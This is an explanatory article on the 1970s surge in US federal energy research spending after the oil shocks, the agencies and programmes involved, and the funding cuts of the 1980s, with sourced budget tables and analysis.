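# The 1970s oil-crisis surge in US energy research and its collapse

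## What was the 1970s energy research surge and what set it off?

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States, and by January the world price had roughly quadrupled. The federal government responded by allocating fuel, planning for rationing and rapidly expanding energy research. It set up new agencies and laboratories and began funding large plants to make fuel from coal and oil shale, and to generate electricity from sunlight and a new type of nuclear reactor. Another jump in the oil price in 1979 led it to expand the effort further. Within a few years it had cut most of the funding. The American Physical Society's *R&D Priorities Within the Department of Energy* puts federal funding for civilian energy research at an average of $6.3 billion a year in 1978–81 and $2.6 billion a year in 1982–90, both in 1996 dollars.

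People still disagree about what the money achieved. *US energy policy moves in ’70s weren’t complete mistakes, speakers say* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2016) reports two views from one forum. Meg Jacobs, who wrote a history of the crisis, thought the crisis's greatest legacy might be public doubt that government can keep energy plentiful and cheap. Jan Mares, a former Department of Energy official, called the research spending "a huge success" but said early-stage research had done better than direct support for projects built on unproven technology.

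### From laboratory to first plant

Energy planners divide the work into research, development and demonstration (RD&D). In research, scientists study questions such as how coal breaks down under heat and pressure or why one material turns more sunlight into current than another. In development, engineers build and test components and pilot units until they know that a process works and roughly what it will cost. A demonstration plant is a first-of-a-kind facility, at or near commercial size, that shows whether the technology runs reliably outside the laboratory. Each stage usually costs far more than the one before.

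One reason economists give for government funding of research is that a firm bears the whole cost of its research but cannot keep the whole gain, because rivals read the results, copy the design and hire the engineers. Firms therefore do less research than would be worthwhile for the country. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal body in charge of nuclear technology, similarly did not expect private industry to invest enough in the long-term research that civilian nuclear power needed, according to *The Department of Energy, 1977-1994*, the department's own history (Fehner and Holl, 1994).

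Energy security is a separate reason. The price a driver pays for imported petrol leaves out the cost that dependence on imports imposes on everyone else when a supplier cuts them off, so the market undervalues substitutes. It also undervalues cleaner processes, which have few buyers as long as polluters pay nothing for their smoke.

The argument that firms cannot capture all the gains from their work is strongest for research and weaker for demonstration, because the owner of a working plant can sell what it makes. Supporters of federal demonstrations answer that a first plant carries risks no single firm will take, and that its lessons help whoever builds the next one. The Reagan administration, which cut the budget, accepted a federal role in long-term, high-risk research but wanted private capital to pay for demonstrations.

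### Federal energy research before 1973

Before the embargo, Washington had programmes for particular fuels but hardly an overall energy programme. The Department of the Interior ran the Office of Coal Research and the Bureau of Mines, and other agencies handled dams, pipelines and gas prices. Fehner and Holl describe the government of those years as a cautious broker that left long-range planning to private industry and to state and local authorities.

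Nuclear power was the exception. Congress created the AEC in 1946 to take over the wartime atomic bomb project, and from the mid-1950s the commission worked to bring reactors to market. It built the first full-scale nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957 under government ownership. It then offered some funding and other help to companies that would design, build and run their own reactors. In 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered a reactor on purely economic grounds and without federal aid, and within four years utilities had ordered 75 nuclear plants. This was the closest thing the government had to an example of taking an energy technology from the laboratory to the market, though new orders had stopped by 1979.

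By the early 1970s the AEC's main hope was the breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. President Richard Nixon made a demonstration breeder by 1980 a national goal in 1971, as the Department of Energy's *Energy Timeline from 1971 to 1980* records. The budget followed. A government memorandum that the State Department has since published breaks down the $772 million first planned for energy research in fiscal year 1974:

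| Programme | Planned funding, fiscal 1974 (millions of dollars of the time) |
|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 475 (of which 323 for the breeder) |
| Coal | 120 |
| Nuclear fusion | 89 |
| Solar | 12 |
| Oil and gas | 9 |

Fission and fusion together took nearly three-quarters of the total. Coal was a distant second, though its funding had been growing fast. According to Thomas Cochran, federal spending on coal research, including mine safety work, rose from $23.3 million in fiscal 1969 to $94.4 million in fiscal 1973.

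The rise in spending began before the embargo. In June 1973, after local electricity and gas shortages, Nixon announced a five-year, $10 billion programme of energy research and told Dixy Lee Ray, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, to draw up a plan for it. The commission delivered the plan on 1 December (Atomic Energy Commission, 1973), by which time the country was in an emergency.

### The embargo and Project Independence

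Interruptions of Middle Eastern oil in 1956 and 1967 did little harm to the US economy because American wells were running below capacity and could pump more. By 1972 imports had reached nearly 30 percent of the country's oil supply, and by 1973 the spare capacity was gone. The *1980 Annual Report to Congress* (1981) of the Energy Information Administration, the Department of Energy's statistical agency, treats the loss of spare capacity as a key reason the embargo hurt so much.

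War broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours on 6 October 1973. Later that month the Organization of Arab Petroleum Exporting Countries placed an embargo on the United States, which was supplying Israel, and began a series of production cuts. Corbett, in *Oil Shock of 1973-74*, an essay for the Federal Reserve's history site, gives the price as $2.90 a barrel before the embargo and $11.65 in January 1974, in dollars of the time. The producers lifted the embargo in March 1974, but the price stayed high. The war was not the only cause of the increase. Oil was sold in dollars, and the dollar's fall had reduced the value of the producers' revenue. OPEC, the wider exporters' cartel, also held a growing share of the world market and could set prices in a way it could not in the 1960s.

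Nixon (1973), in *Address given by Richard Nixon (7 November 1973)*, warned that petroleum supplies that winter would fall at least 10 and perhaps 17 percent short of demand. He asked Americans to turn down their thermostats and drive more slowly. For the longer term, he announced Project Independence, stating its goal in two ways that do not quite match. The country was to develop "the potential" to do without foreign energy by the end of the decade, and it was to meet its needs from its own resources by 1980. He modeled the project on the Manhattan Project, which had built the atomic bomb, and the Apollo moon landings, and he promised to spend far more than the Manhattan Project had cost.

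The comparison overlooked that in both of those projects the government was the only customer and could accept almost any price for the result, whereas a new fuel has to sell against oil. Buck (1982), in *A History of the Energy Research and Development Administration*, notes that many government agencies use the technology they develop, but that the agency that inherited this task had to hand its work over to industry and so needed products the market would accept.

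Money went to energy research immediately, especially to coal. Time's *Energy Alternatives to Oil*, a report from the period, described a proposal to raise federal spending on coal research from $167.2 million to $405 million in a single year, much of it for turning coal into gas and oil.

### ERDA and the Department of Energy

Nixon had asked Congress for a single energy research agency before the embargo and asked again during it. Watergate and disputes between committees held the bill up for most of a year. President Gerald Ford signed it in October 1974. The law abolished the AEC, which critics had accused of both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Safety regulation went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research went to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which opened in January 1975.

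ERDA began with 7,222 transferred employees and an estimated fiscal 1975 budget of $3.6 billion, including money for nuclear weapons work. Most of its staff and money came from the AEC. Coal research came from the Interior Department, and solar heating and geothermal projects came from the National Science Foundation. The agency was meant to cover every form of energy, but it started out largely as a nuclear organisation.

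Its first head, the engineer Robert Seamans, sent Congress a research plan in June 1975. He relied on existing fuels and conservation until 1985. Between 1985 and 2000 he wanted an industry making liquid or gaseous synthetic fuel from coal, oil shale or similar material. After 2000 he looked to breeder reactors, fusion and solar electricity. Earlier shifts from one main fuel to another had taken about sixty years, and he thought this one would have to take half as long. He blamed the crisis on a lack of good choices, so he preferred to explore every promising option rather than commit to a few. He wanted government to do only what industry could not start for itself, and industry to take the lead as a technology neared the market. According to the National Research Council's *Energy Research at DOE* (2001), critics complained that he had neglected conservation. A revised plan in 1976 ranked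 it alongside several new sources of supply.

Meanwhile, imports rose from 35.4 percent of American petroleum supply in 1974 to 46.5 percent in 1977. Congress was still unwilling to pay for commercial plants. It removed $6 billion in loan guarantees for synthetic fuels from ERDA's 1976 authorisation. Under the guarantees, the government would have repaid lenders if a project defaulted.

President Jimmy Carter, who took office in January 1977, dropped the goal of energy independence and put more emphasis on using less energy. He also persuaded Congress to merge ERDA with the agencies that controlled oil prices and allocation. The new Department of Energy (DOE) opened on 1 October 1977 with about 20,000 employees and an annual budget of $10.4 billion, again including nuclear weapons. It was first organised by stage of RD&D rather than by fuel. Basic research had its own office, an assistant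 secretary for energy technology ran development, and projects that had proved feasible were to pass to officials who knew the energy markets. About two years later, a new secretary, Charles Duncan, returned to separate divisions for nuclear, fossil and solar energy.

### The 1979 price rise and the Energy Security Act

The Iranian revolution set off the next oil shock. By January 1979 Iranian output had fallen by 4.8 million barrels a day, about 7 percent of world production, according to Graefe's *Oil Shock of 1978-79*, also written for the Federal Reserve's history site. The price of oil more than doubled between April 1979 and April 1980, but Graefe doubts that the lost output was the main cause. World demand was already strong, and buyers who feared worse shortages began to hoard. Iran had supplied only 5 percent of America's oil, yet by early summer 1979 drivers were queuing for petrol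 across the country.

Gersic, Foreso and Land (1984), in *Possible Effects of Changing World Crude Petroleum Prices*, a study for the US International Trade Commission, give OPEC's average official price for each year:

| Year | Dollars per barrel (dollars of each year) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 3.39 | Embargo; Project Independence |
| 1974 | 11.29 | Embargo ends; Congress creates ERDA |
| 1978 | 12.03 | First full year of DOE |
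| 1979 | 18.67 | Iranian revolution |
| 1980 | 30.87 | Energy Security Act |
| 1981 | 34.50 | Reagan takes office |

General inflation accounts for part of the increase in oil prices. The Chicago Fed (1986) calculated that imported crude peaked at about 14 times its early 1973 price, or more than six times after adjusting for inflation. The real price fell slightly between the two shocks.

On 15 July 1979 Carter proposed to spend $88 billion over a decade on synthetic fuels. Congress debated his energy proposals for nearly a year, and he signed the Energy Security Act on 30 June 1980. The act created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, with an initial $20 billion to back commercial plants. By then the emergency was fading. The petrol queues had gone by the late summer of 1979, and oil imports fell by more than 20 percent in 1980 as higher prices and a weak economy cut demand.

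### What officials believed about oil

Officials regarded imported oil as a strategic danger, with good reason after the embargo. A federal study, *World Petroleum Availability 1980-2000* (1980), held that most of the country's energy decisions over the next two decades, including how fast to develop synthetic fuels, depended critically on the issue of oil imports.

Planners also expected oil to keep getting scarcer and more expensive. The public was angry about queues and prices but much less convinced of long-run scarcity. In a January 1974 Gallup poll cited by Fehner and Holl, 25 percent of Americans blamed the oil companies for the shortages, 23 percent blamed the federal government, and only 7 percent blamed the Arab nations. Almost nobody blamed the depletion of reserves. In July 1979, a large majority still thought that companies and governments had contrived the crisis.

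The Energy Information Administration's forecasts were fairly careful. The agency rejected the fear, common after the embargo, that the world was about to exhaust its oil. It thought the country was "running out of inexpensive energy" because new fields would tend to be smaller, deeper and harder to find. Its staff warned that their forecasts described one possible future, not what would happen. But none of their three paths for the 1980s had the world oil price falling after inflation. The price stayed roughly level in one, rose by about 3 percent a year in another, and rose by 4.5 percent a year in the third.

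The Energy Information Administration's long-range forecast, *Energy transitions*, prepared for the same annual report, assumed a world oil price of "$42-$93/bbl in 2000 and $58-$134/bbl in 2020", in 1979 dollars. Even the lowest figure was more than a third above OPEC's average price for 1980.

Much of the case for demonstration plants depended on forecasts like this one. A synthetic fuel plant takes years to build, and without a subsidy it can cover its costs only if oil is expensive when it opens. The security argument could justify some extra cost as insurance, but how much extra still depended on the price of oil.

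Officials kept projecting higher oil prices after real prices had begun to fall. Graefe dates the start of that long decline to the middle of 1980. The government's 1982 outlook projected oil at $59.06 a barrel in 1990, in dollars of that year, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review*. OPEC cut its benchmark price from $34 to $29 a barrel early in 1983, but that October DOE still projected $56 to $59 for 2000 and $81 to $86 for 2010, in 1982 dollars.

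## How much money was spent, on what, and how fast did it rise and fall?

After inflation, federal funding for energy research rose about three and a half times between fiscal 1973 and fiscal 1979. By fiscal 1987 it had fallen by 60 percent. In *U.S. Federal Investments in Energy R&D*, a paper for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Dooley (2008) puts the total for 1961–2008 at nearly $172 billion in 2005 dollars, with nearly 24 percent of it spent in 1974–1980. That is about $41 billion over seven years, or $5.9 billion a year, a little under twice the average of $3.2 billion a year for the other 41 years.

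Dooley's figures for single years match an annual series that is not adjusted for inflation, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal funding for R&D and R&D plant, by budget function*. The table below converts that series to 2005 dollars using the GDP deflator, a price index for the whole economy, as Dooley did. It is the most useful series for this episode because it begins well before the embargo and covers both energy technology and the basic science behind it. Series built from the Department of Energy's own budgets start in 1978, after most of the increase had happened.

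| Fiscal year | Millions of dollars of the time | Billions of 2005 dollars | Share of all federal R&D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 574 | 2.34 | 3.7 |
| 1971 | 556 | 2.16 | 3.6 |
| 1972 | 574 | 2.13 | 3.5 |
| 1973 | 630 | 2.22 | 3.8 |
| 1974 | 759 | 2.45 | 4.4 |
| 1975 | 1,363 | 4.02 | 7.2 |
| 1976 | 1,649 | 4.60 | 7.9 |
| 1977 | 2,562 | 6.72 | 10.9 |
| 1978 | 3,134 | 7.68 | 12.1 |
| 1979 | 3,461 | 7.83 | 12.3 |
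| 1980 | 3,603 | 7.47 | 12.1 |
| 1981 | 3,501 | 6.64 | 10.4 |
| 1982 | 3,012 | 5.38 | 8.3 |
| 1983 | 2,578 | 4.43 | 6.6 |
| 1984 | 2,581 | 4.28 | 5.8 |
| 1985 | 2,389 | 3.84 | 4.8 |
| 1986 | 2,286 | 3.60 | 4.3 |
| 1987 | 2,053 | 3.14 | 3.6 |
| 1988 | 2,126 | 3.15 | 3.6 |
| 1989 | 2,419 | 3.45 | 3.9 |
| 1990 | 2,726 | 3.74 | 4.3 |

Fiscal 1975 was the first full budget year after the embargo, since fiscal 1974 had begun in July 1973. Energy research funding rose 64 percent in real terms that year and another 46 percent in fiscal 1977. It began to fall in real terms in fiscal 1980, when the budget grew by 4 percent but prices rose by 9 percent. The deepest single-year cuts came in 1982 and 1983, at a little under a fifth each.

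By 1987, energy's share of federal research spending had fallen back to its pre-embargo level, but spending on energy research was still about 40 percent higher than in 1973 after inflation. The share fell further than the spending partly because defence research grew quickly, from $14.9 billion in 1980 to $39.2 billion in 1987, not adjusted for inflation.

The series leaves out the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's initial $20 billion, which was more than five times the entire energy research budget for 1980.

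### Where the increase went

The nuclear budget, already by far the largest, kept growing after the embargo, but other programmes grew much faster from very small beginnings. Dooley gives these figures, in 2005 dollars:

| Programme | 1974 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil energy | $143 million | $1.41 billion |
| Renewable energy | $32 million | $1.36 billion |
| Energy efficiency | $29 million | $511 million |

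Renewable energy funding grew 42-fold in five years. The tenfold rise for fossil energy is harder to interpret, because Dooley charts the synthetic fuels programme separately. The $120 million first planned for coal in fiscal 1974 alone is worth nearly $390 million in 2005 dollars. From that base, fossil research grew three- or fourfold.

Annual funding for the breeder reactor rose by about the same amount as funding for either fossil or renewable energy, but sooner. It went from $643 million in 1973 to $1.69 billion in 1977, when it made up a quarter of the energy research budget. The breeder programme cost nearly $16 billion from 1968 to 1985, four times as much as the federal synthetic fuels programme, which cost about $4 billion from 1970 to 1984. A short programme of large solar demonstrations cost about $2 billion from 1978 to 1982.

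### Which programmes lost most

No single series splits the budget by programme for every year from 1970 to 1990. The American Physical Society gives the fullest breakdown, with yearly averages for two periods in 1996 dollars (adding about a fifth converts them to 2005 dollars). Its figures leave out basic science, but GAO, Congress's audit office, included it when comparing fiscal 1980 with fiscal 1990 (GAO 1990). The last column gives GAO's changes, adjusted for inflation.

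| Programme | Average 1978–81 (millions of 1996 dollars) | Average 1982–90 (millions of 1996 dollars) | Change (%) | GAO: change 1980–90 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 2,162 | 981 | −55 | −80 |
| Fossil, with clean coal | 1,538 | 577 | −62 | −69 (without clean coal) |
| Renewables | 1,290 | 253 | −80 | about −90 |
| Nuclear fusion | 716 | 545 | −24 | −42 |
| Efficiency | 596 | 198 | −67 | −58 |
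| Basic science | not counted | not counted | – | about +50 |
| Total of those counted | 6,301 | 2,554 | −59 | – |

Renewables lost the largest proportion of their funding on both measures, while fission lost the most money. The fast breeder had received about three-quarters of the fission budget in 1978–81, so the end of that programme explains much of the fall. The breeder was still funded in the early 1980s, which is why fission's fall looks smaller in the nine-year average than in the comparison of 1980 with 1990.

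Funding for fossil energy research fell by more than two-thirds between 1980 and 1990, or by roughly a quarter if the clean coal programme is included. That programme helped companies demonstrate less polluting ways of burning coal, and in fiscal 1990 it received $554 million, more than the $418 million for all other fossil research. By then, however, fossil energy work had largely moved away from making liquid fuel.

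Basic science was the exception to the cuts. The GAO category covers particle and nuclear physics, including the Superconducting Supercollider, a giant particle accelerator, so much of the growth had little to do with energy supply. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal funding for basic research, by budget function* shows that a narrower measure, basic research within the energy budget, also rose, from $157 million in 1978 to $456 million in 1986, an increase of more than 80 percent after inflation.

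From fiscal 1983 on, Congress generally gave the fossil, renewable, conservation and reactor programmes more than the administration requested, though not enough to restore the earlier level. An earlier GAO review found that the administration's request for fiscal 1987 would have put these programmes 76 percent below their 1981 appropriations, while raising basic science by 63 percent. A series based on budget requests therefore exaggerates the fall.

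### Why sources disagree about the peak

Funding peaked in 1978, 1979 or 1980, depending on the source. Inflation-adjusted funding in those three years varied by no more than 5 percent, so small differences in method change which year ranks highest.

The peak year depends mostly on how spending is adjusted for inflation. The energy research budget peaked in fiscal 1980 in dollars of the time, but in fiscal 1979 when adjusted with the GDP deflator. Adjusting with consumer prices instead would put the peak in 1978, because they rose by about 11 percent in 1979, slightly faster than the budget.

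Inflation can also make the increase look much steeper. GAO described the rise from $622 million in 1973 to about $4.7 billion in fiscal 1981 as nearly eightfold. That is correct in dollars of the time, but adjusted for inflation the rise was about fourfold.

Analysts also count the money at different stages. Budget authority is the sum Congress permits an agency to commit in a year. Obligations are the sums the agency commits through contracts and grants, and outlays are the cash it pays out. Builders of a large plant may draw on one year's authority for several years, so outlays tend to peak later and fall more gently than budget authority. The National Center's series uses obligations up to 1977 and budget authority from 1978, so the change between those two years is a little uncertain.

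Estimates of spending also depend on what counts as energy research. The Congressional Research Service's *Renewable Energy R&D Funding History* (2018) leaves out basic science and finds a peak of about $8.6 billion in fiscal 1979, in 2016 dollars. Visualizing Energy's *Is U.S. Department of Energy spending aligned with the nation's needs?*, which uses a Tufts University database and also covers only energy technology, gives about $9.9 billion for 1978, in 2020 dollars. Much of the gap comes from the different price years. In 2005 dollars, the figures are roughly $7.1 billion and $7.6 billion. The Tufts database starts in 1978, so it cannot show whether funding was still rising that year or had already levelled off.

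The figures also differ because, for years before 2000, the National Center's series leaves out "R&D plant", the construction and major equipment of research facilities. This probably explains why the American Physical Society's average for technology programmes alone, about $7.5 billion a year for 1978–81 in 2005 dollars, is slightly higher than the National Center's average for technology and basic science together.

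The Society's figure of $9.7 billion (in 1995 dollars) for energy research in 1978 is hard to accept. Its own programme table adds up to $25.2 billion (in 1996 dollars) for 1978–81, which would leave an average of only about $5.1 billion for each of the other three years. Yet the administration requested about $7.1 billion for fiscal 1980. The table agrees much better with other sources than the $9.7 billion figure does.

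### How far did funding fall?

The Tufts figures show energy technology funding falling by about four-fifths, from $9.9 billion in 1978 to $1.9 billion in 1998 (in 2020 dollars). Dooley's figures for the 1980s show a smaller fall of a little over half, from $6.64 billion in 1981 to $3.15 billion in 1988 (in 2005 dollars).

The difference is partly due to the dates, because the Tufts comparison starts near the peak of funding and runs for another decade after 1988, to a year close to the low point. The rest is mostly due to Dooley's inclusion of basic science. In the National Center's series, funding fell by about 64 percent between 1978 and 1997, nearly the same span as the Tufts comparison. Basic science and related research grew from about 20 percent of the federal energy research budget to nearly 40 percent during the 1980s, and to nearly 50 percent by 1995. Funding shrank much less for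 laboratories doing materials science or chemistry than for engineers working on reactors, solar plants or coal conversion.

Funding for energy technology research continued to decline well into the 1990s. The Belfer Center's *Role of R&D and the Changing R&D Paradigm*, a chapter from a presidential advisory panel's 1997 review, compares 1997 budgets with those of fiscal 1978, adjusted for inflation. Fossil research received 21 percent of its 1978 funding, renewables 18.5 percent and fission 3.7 percent. Energy technology research made up only 8 percent of the Department of Energy's budget. Most of the budget went to nuclear weapons, the clean-up of weapons sites and basic science.

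Dooley also reports that energy exceeded 10 percent of all federal research in 1977–1981 and has made up only about 1 percent since the mid-1990s. The first figure holds up, but the second owes much to a change in classification. In the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics series, energy's share fell from 3.3 percent in 1997 to 1.3 percent in 1998, mainly because budget officials moved many Department of Energy programmes, worth about $1.4 billion, from "energy" to "general science". Under the old definition, the 1998 share would still have been about 3 percent. Energy's share therefore fell from 12 percent to about 3, and the reclassification accounts for most of the remaining drop to 1.

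### Private companies cut back too

Companies increased their own energy research after the embargo and then reduced it. *The Rise and Decline of U.S. Private Sector Investments in Energy R&D* (Dooley, 2010) compares two surveys of company research. The National Science Foundation surveyed more than 20,000 firms in all industries, while the Energy Information Administration surveyed only two dozen or so of the largest oil and gas companies.

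Private spending on energy research peaked at $3.7–6.7 billion a year in 1980–82, in 2010 dollars, depending on the survey. By 1999 it had fallen to $1–1.8 billion, a drop of at least half whichever estimates are used. It had recovered to $2.2–3.4 billion by about 2010. Throughout, the work mainly served the needs of oil and gas companies, so it was never a close substitute for federal spending on solar power or reactors.

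Companies did not make up for the decline in government spending. According to Dooley's *Energy R&D in the United States* (1999), combined public and private spending fell from a peak of $11.6 billion in 1980 to a 23-year low of $4.4 billion in 1996. Dooley attributes the later part of the private decline to lower energy prices and to the deregulation of electricity and gas utilities.

According to the Belfer Center chapter, public funding for energy technology research also fell between 1985 and 1995 in Germany, Italy, Britain and Canada. Japan, which imported more than 80 percent of its energy, was the only member of the G7 group of large economies known to have avoided a decline.

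### Federal spending today

Federal funding has recovered considerably since the 1990s but remains below its 1970s level. Gallagher and Anadon's *DOE Budget Authority for Energy Research, Development, and Demonstration Database* (2025) puts it at $5.8 billion for fiscal 2025, in 2020 dollars. That is a little under 60 percent of the $9.9 billion figure for 1978, which comes from the same database. Adding basic energy sciences brings the 2025 figure to $7.8 billion. Efficiency is the only major programme with more money than in 1978, about two and a half times as much according to Visualizing Energy.

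The gap is wider relative to national income, because the economy has grown a great deal since then. O'Rear, Adeyemo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Federal Investments in Advancing Energy Innovation*, calculate that the Department of Energy's energy RD&D came to 0.14 percent of GDP in 1979 and 0.07 percent in 2023. Laws passed in 2021 and 2022 also gave the department a one-time $85 billion for energy innovation, but $82 billion of that was for demonstrating and deploying technologies, and very little went to laboratory research.

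For fiscal 2026, the administration asked Congress for $2.9 billion for energy research in 2020 dollars, about half the 2025 level, according to Gallagher and Anadon. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal budget authority for Energy (270) R&D and R&D plant* shows energy R&D falling by two-thirds, from $5.9 billion to $1.9 billion in current dollars. This fall is steeper partly because the proposal would take back money from the 2021 infrastructure law, and the National Center counts that money as negative spending. Fossil energy research, for example, appears as minus $413 million.

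## Why was the money cut in the 1980s?

The deep cuts began as a policy decision by the Reagan administration, which proposed them in 1981, when OPEC's average oil price was higher than in any earlier year. The administration's view of what government should pay for explains when the cuts began and, for the most part, which programmes were cut. The depth of the cuts also depended on Congress, which restored part of the money, and on the later fall in oil prices, which removed the main argument for restoring the rest. The federal deficit and disappointment with the projects mattered less.

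### Did the fall begin before Reagan?

Funding began to decline under Carter. After inflation, it fell by 5 percent in fiscal 1980 and by 11 percent in fiscal 1981. Nearly a third of fiscal 1981 had passed when Reagan took office in January 1981. GAO's *Energy R&D* (1987), a review of the cuts and their effects, treats the 1981 budget as the last to reflect Carter's priorities. On that basis, about a quarter of the drop between the 1979 peak and 1987 came before Reagan's policies took effect.

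Inflation caused most of this early decline in funding, because the budget barely changed in nominal dollars. Carter and Congress were still interested in energy, as they showed by creating the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980.

### Were falling oil prices the cause?

Oil prices fell too late to have caused the first cuts:

| Date | Oil price (dollars of the time) | Energy research budget (changes after inflation) |
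|---|---|---|
| 1980 | OPEC average rises to $30.87 | Down 5% in fiscal 1980 |
| 1981 | OPEC average reaches $34.50 | New administration proposes deep cuts for fiscal 1982 and 1983 |
| Early 1983 | OPEC cuts its benchmark from $34 to $29 | Down 19% in fiscal 1982 and 18% in fiscal 1983 |
| March 1986 | Under $15 | Nine-tenths of the fall from 1979 to 1987 has already happened |

The 1986 price comes from a Roper poll question reproduced in *Trends in Public Perceptions and Preferences on Energy and Environmental Policy* (Farhar, 1993). The question gave the earlier peak as over $40, well above OPEC's average official price.

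The new administration cut research into oil substitutes even though its own forecasters still expected oil to become much more expensive. The oil market was calmer than it had been under Carter, with real prices slipping and imports falling.

Cheap oil mattered more later in the decade. By 1985, according to the National Research Council, more efficient energy use and large new finds of oil and gas had weakened OPEC's control over oil prices and the belief that the world was running short. Anyone who wanted to restore the 1970s programmes now had to defend fuels that would cost far more than oil. Funding fell by another 13 percent after inflation in fiscal 1987, the first full budget year after oil prices crashed.

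### The new rule for federal research

In the 1970s the government supported energy technologies from basic research to the market. The Reagan administration wanted to fund only "long-term, high-risk, high-payoff" work, which it took to mean everything up to "proof of concept", the point at which researchers can tell whether an innovation is feasible. It argued that risks were easier to define and predict after that point, so private investors could take them on.

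GAO's *Analysis Of The Energy Research And Development Budget Proposal Process* (1982) shows how this rule was applied in preparing the fiscal 1983 budget. The department sent its proposal to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, on 15 September 1981. Ten days later OMB set a spending limit for the whole department that was about $3 billion lower, and gave it ten more days to comply.

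OMB's staff then applied a stricter test to fossil, solar, geothermal and conservation research. They would keep general work on subjects such as materials and catalysis, but not long-term work to speed the development of a particular technology, such as high-temperature turbines. A pilot plant could keep running only if it would earn the government money or closing it would cost more than completing it. A new solar thermal plant at Barstow, California, due to start that spring, would get no operating money for 1983.

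After this review and the department's appeals, the fossil energy request was 65 percent below what the department had submitted. Conservation and renewables were down 32 percent and nuclear fission 27 percent, while basic and general science was up 7 percent.

The White House went further than its published policy required, and Reagan's energy secretary, James Edwards, objected. He wrote to OMB that its test would limit the government to the most basic research and stop proof-of-concept work that industry needed to see finished before taking over a technology. He wanted to keep to the rule the administration had announced. Edwards appealed decisions worth $991 million across the department, including its weapons work, and won back $214.5 million.

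### What Congress restored

For fiscal 1983 the administration requested a total of about $200 million for solar, conservation and fossil research, compared with $2.3 billion in 1981. Congress allowed more in its budget resolution of June 1982, which was a spending plan rather than a final appropriation. The resolution included $400 million for fossil energy, against a request for $106.9 million, and $387 million for conservation, against a request for $22 million. The conservation figures probably include grants as well as research.

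Congress restored money to programmes outside nuclear power, most noticeably in fiscal 1983 and 1984. These programmes still lost heavily in fiscal 1982 and 1983, but Congress then kept them fairly stable. The table compares what the administration wanted with what Congress had done by fiscal 1986, using GAO figures that are not adjusted for inflation. Prices rose by about a fifth over the five years, so the real cuts were deeper.

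| Programme | Enacted 1981 ($ million) | Enacted 1986 ($ million) | Change (%) | What the administration sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid fuel and gas from coal | almost 600 | 77 | −87 | An end to demonstration plants |
| Coal combustion | – | – | −23 | Cuts of as much as 83% |
| Fuel cells | – | – | +6 | Steep cuts |
| Clean coal demonstrations | 0 | 99 | new | No such programme |
| Solar, wind and geothermal | 597 | 126 | −79 | An end to most demonstrations |
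| Conservation | 293 | 170 | −42 | For 1983, an end to the transport, industry and buildings programmes |
| Existing types of reactor | 41 | 48 | +17 | Increases |
| Breeder and other advanced reactors | – | 129 | down by several hundred million dollars | Completion of the Clinch River breeder |

Congress gave the most support to conservation and to cleaner ways of burning coal, which electric utilities wanted. It started the clean coal programme over the department's opposition. It gave much less support to renewables, where funding cuts ranged from 68 percent for wind to 89 percent for solar heating and cooling of buildings. Congress did not revive the large coal conversion plants after the department abandoned them.

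The restorations made a large difference to some budgets. For fiscal 1987, the administration requested 76 percent less for conservation research than the 1981 level, whereas Congress had cut that budget by 42 percent by fiscal 1986. But Congress also made one important cut against the department's wishes, ending funding in fiscal 1984 for the Clinch River breeder reactor, a demonstration plant planned for Tennessee.

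### Did officials apply the rule fairly?

Philip Sharp, who chaired a House subcommittee on fossil and synthetic fuels, asked GAO to investigate complaints that officials invoked the rule only against technologies they disliked. The auditors found that the department had never precisely defined "long-term", "high-risk" or "high-payoff". To decide which technologies fitted the description, they relied largely on the Energy Research Advisory Board, an independent panel that advised the department. They then checked whether those technologies had done better in budget requests between fiscal 1981 and 1987.

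Outside nuclear power, the cuts generally fell less heavily on exploratory research than on demonstrations and marketing schemes, which mostly disappeared. The most exploratory part of the coal programme grew from 7 to 33 percent of the coal budget. The equivalent part of the conservation programme, which covered subjects such as insulation materials and engine combustion, grew from 3 to 21 percent of the conservation budget.

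Civilian nuclear reactors were the exception. A presidential statement in October 1981 backed nuclear power and specifically the completion of the Clinch River breeder reactor, although the administration was refusing to pay for demonstration plants elsewhere. But GAO concluded in 1982 that breeders might not be economical until after 2025 because uranium was plentiful, and the advisory board had recommended postponing any demonstration. The department planned to end work on a longer-term gas-cooled reactor and spend more on existing reactor types, partly for safety research after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

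After Congress ended Clinch River, officials applied the rule about stages of research to reactors more consistently. For fiscal 1987, however, they put military needs first, proposing to cut civilian work on advanced reactors by 61 percent but nearer-term work on existing types by only 15 percent. The choice of programmes therefore reflected both the rule and a preference for nuclear power.

### Did industry take over the abandoned work?

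The rule was based on the assumption that companies would pay for the later stages, but GAO found little sign that they had. Research spending by 25 large energy companies rose only 3.8 percent between 1981 and 1984, and excluding petroleum research, it fell 17 percent. The Electric Power Research Institute, which works for the utilities, had a flat inflation-adjusted budget from 1981 to 1986.

The Gas Research Institute doubled its budget over the same years, but it did not use the increase to replace lost federal work. Between 1980 and 1986, federal support for its research on making gas from coal fell by 88 percent, and the institute, whose private funding for this research had depended on public money, cut its own spending by 55 percent.

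Low oil prices and flat electricity demand had reduced the likely profits from energy research. Costs also rise most steeply at the demonstration stage, from which the government was withdrawing. The advisory board had warned in 1981 that the two institutes' budgets were far too small for plants costing a billion dollars or more. Some industries could not organise the research at all. Thousands of architects, builders and suppliers shared the market for energy-saving buildings, and none could expect to recover the cost of research that improved everyone's designs.

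American solar cell manufacturers, many owned by oil companies, increased their research after the cuts and spent $85 million on it in 1984, with help from federal tax credits. Their share of the world market still fell from 75 percent in 1980 to 47 percent in 1984, partly because of foreign competition. The cuts hardly affected petroleum research, because the industry had always paid for nearly all of it.

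The department accepted the review's findings but pointed out that some technologies had remained in use after their projects were cancelled. A Texaco process for turning coal into gas, for example, was in commercial use at two American plants. The auditors concluded that the cuts had delayed new technology, but that the delay would be very costly only if energy prices rose quickly again.

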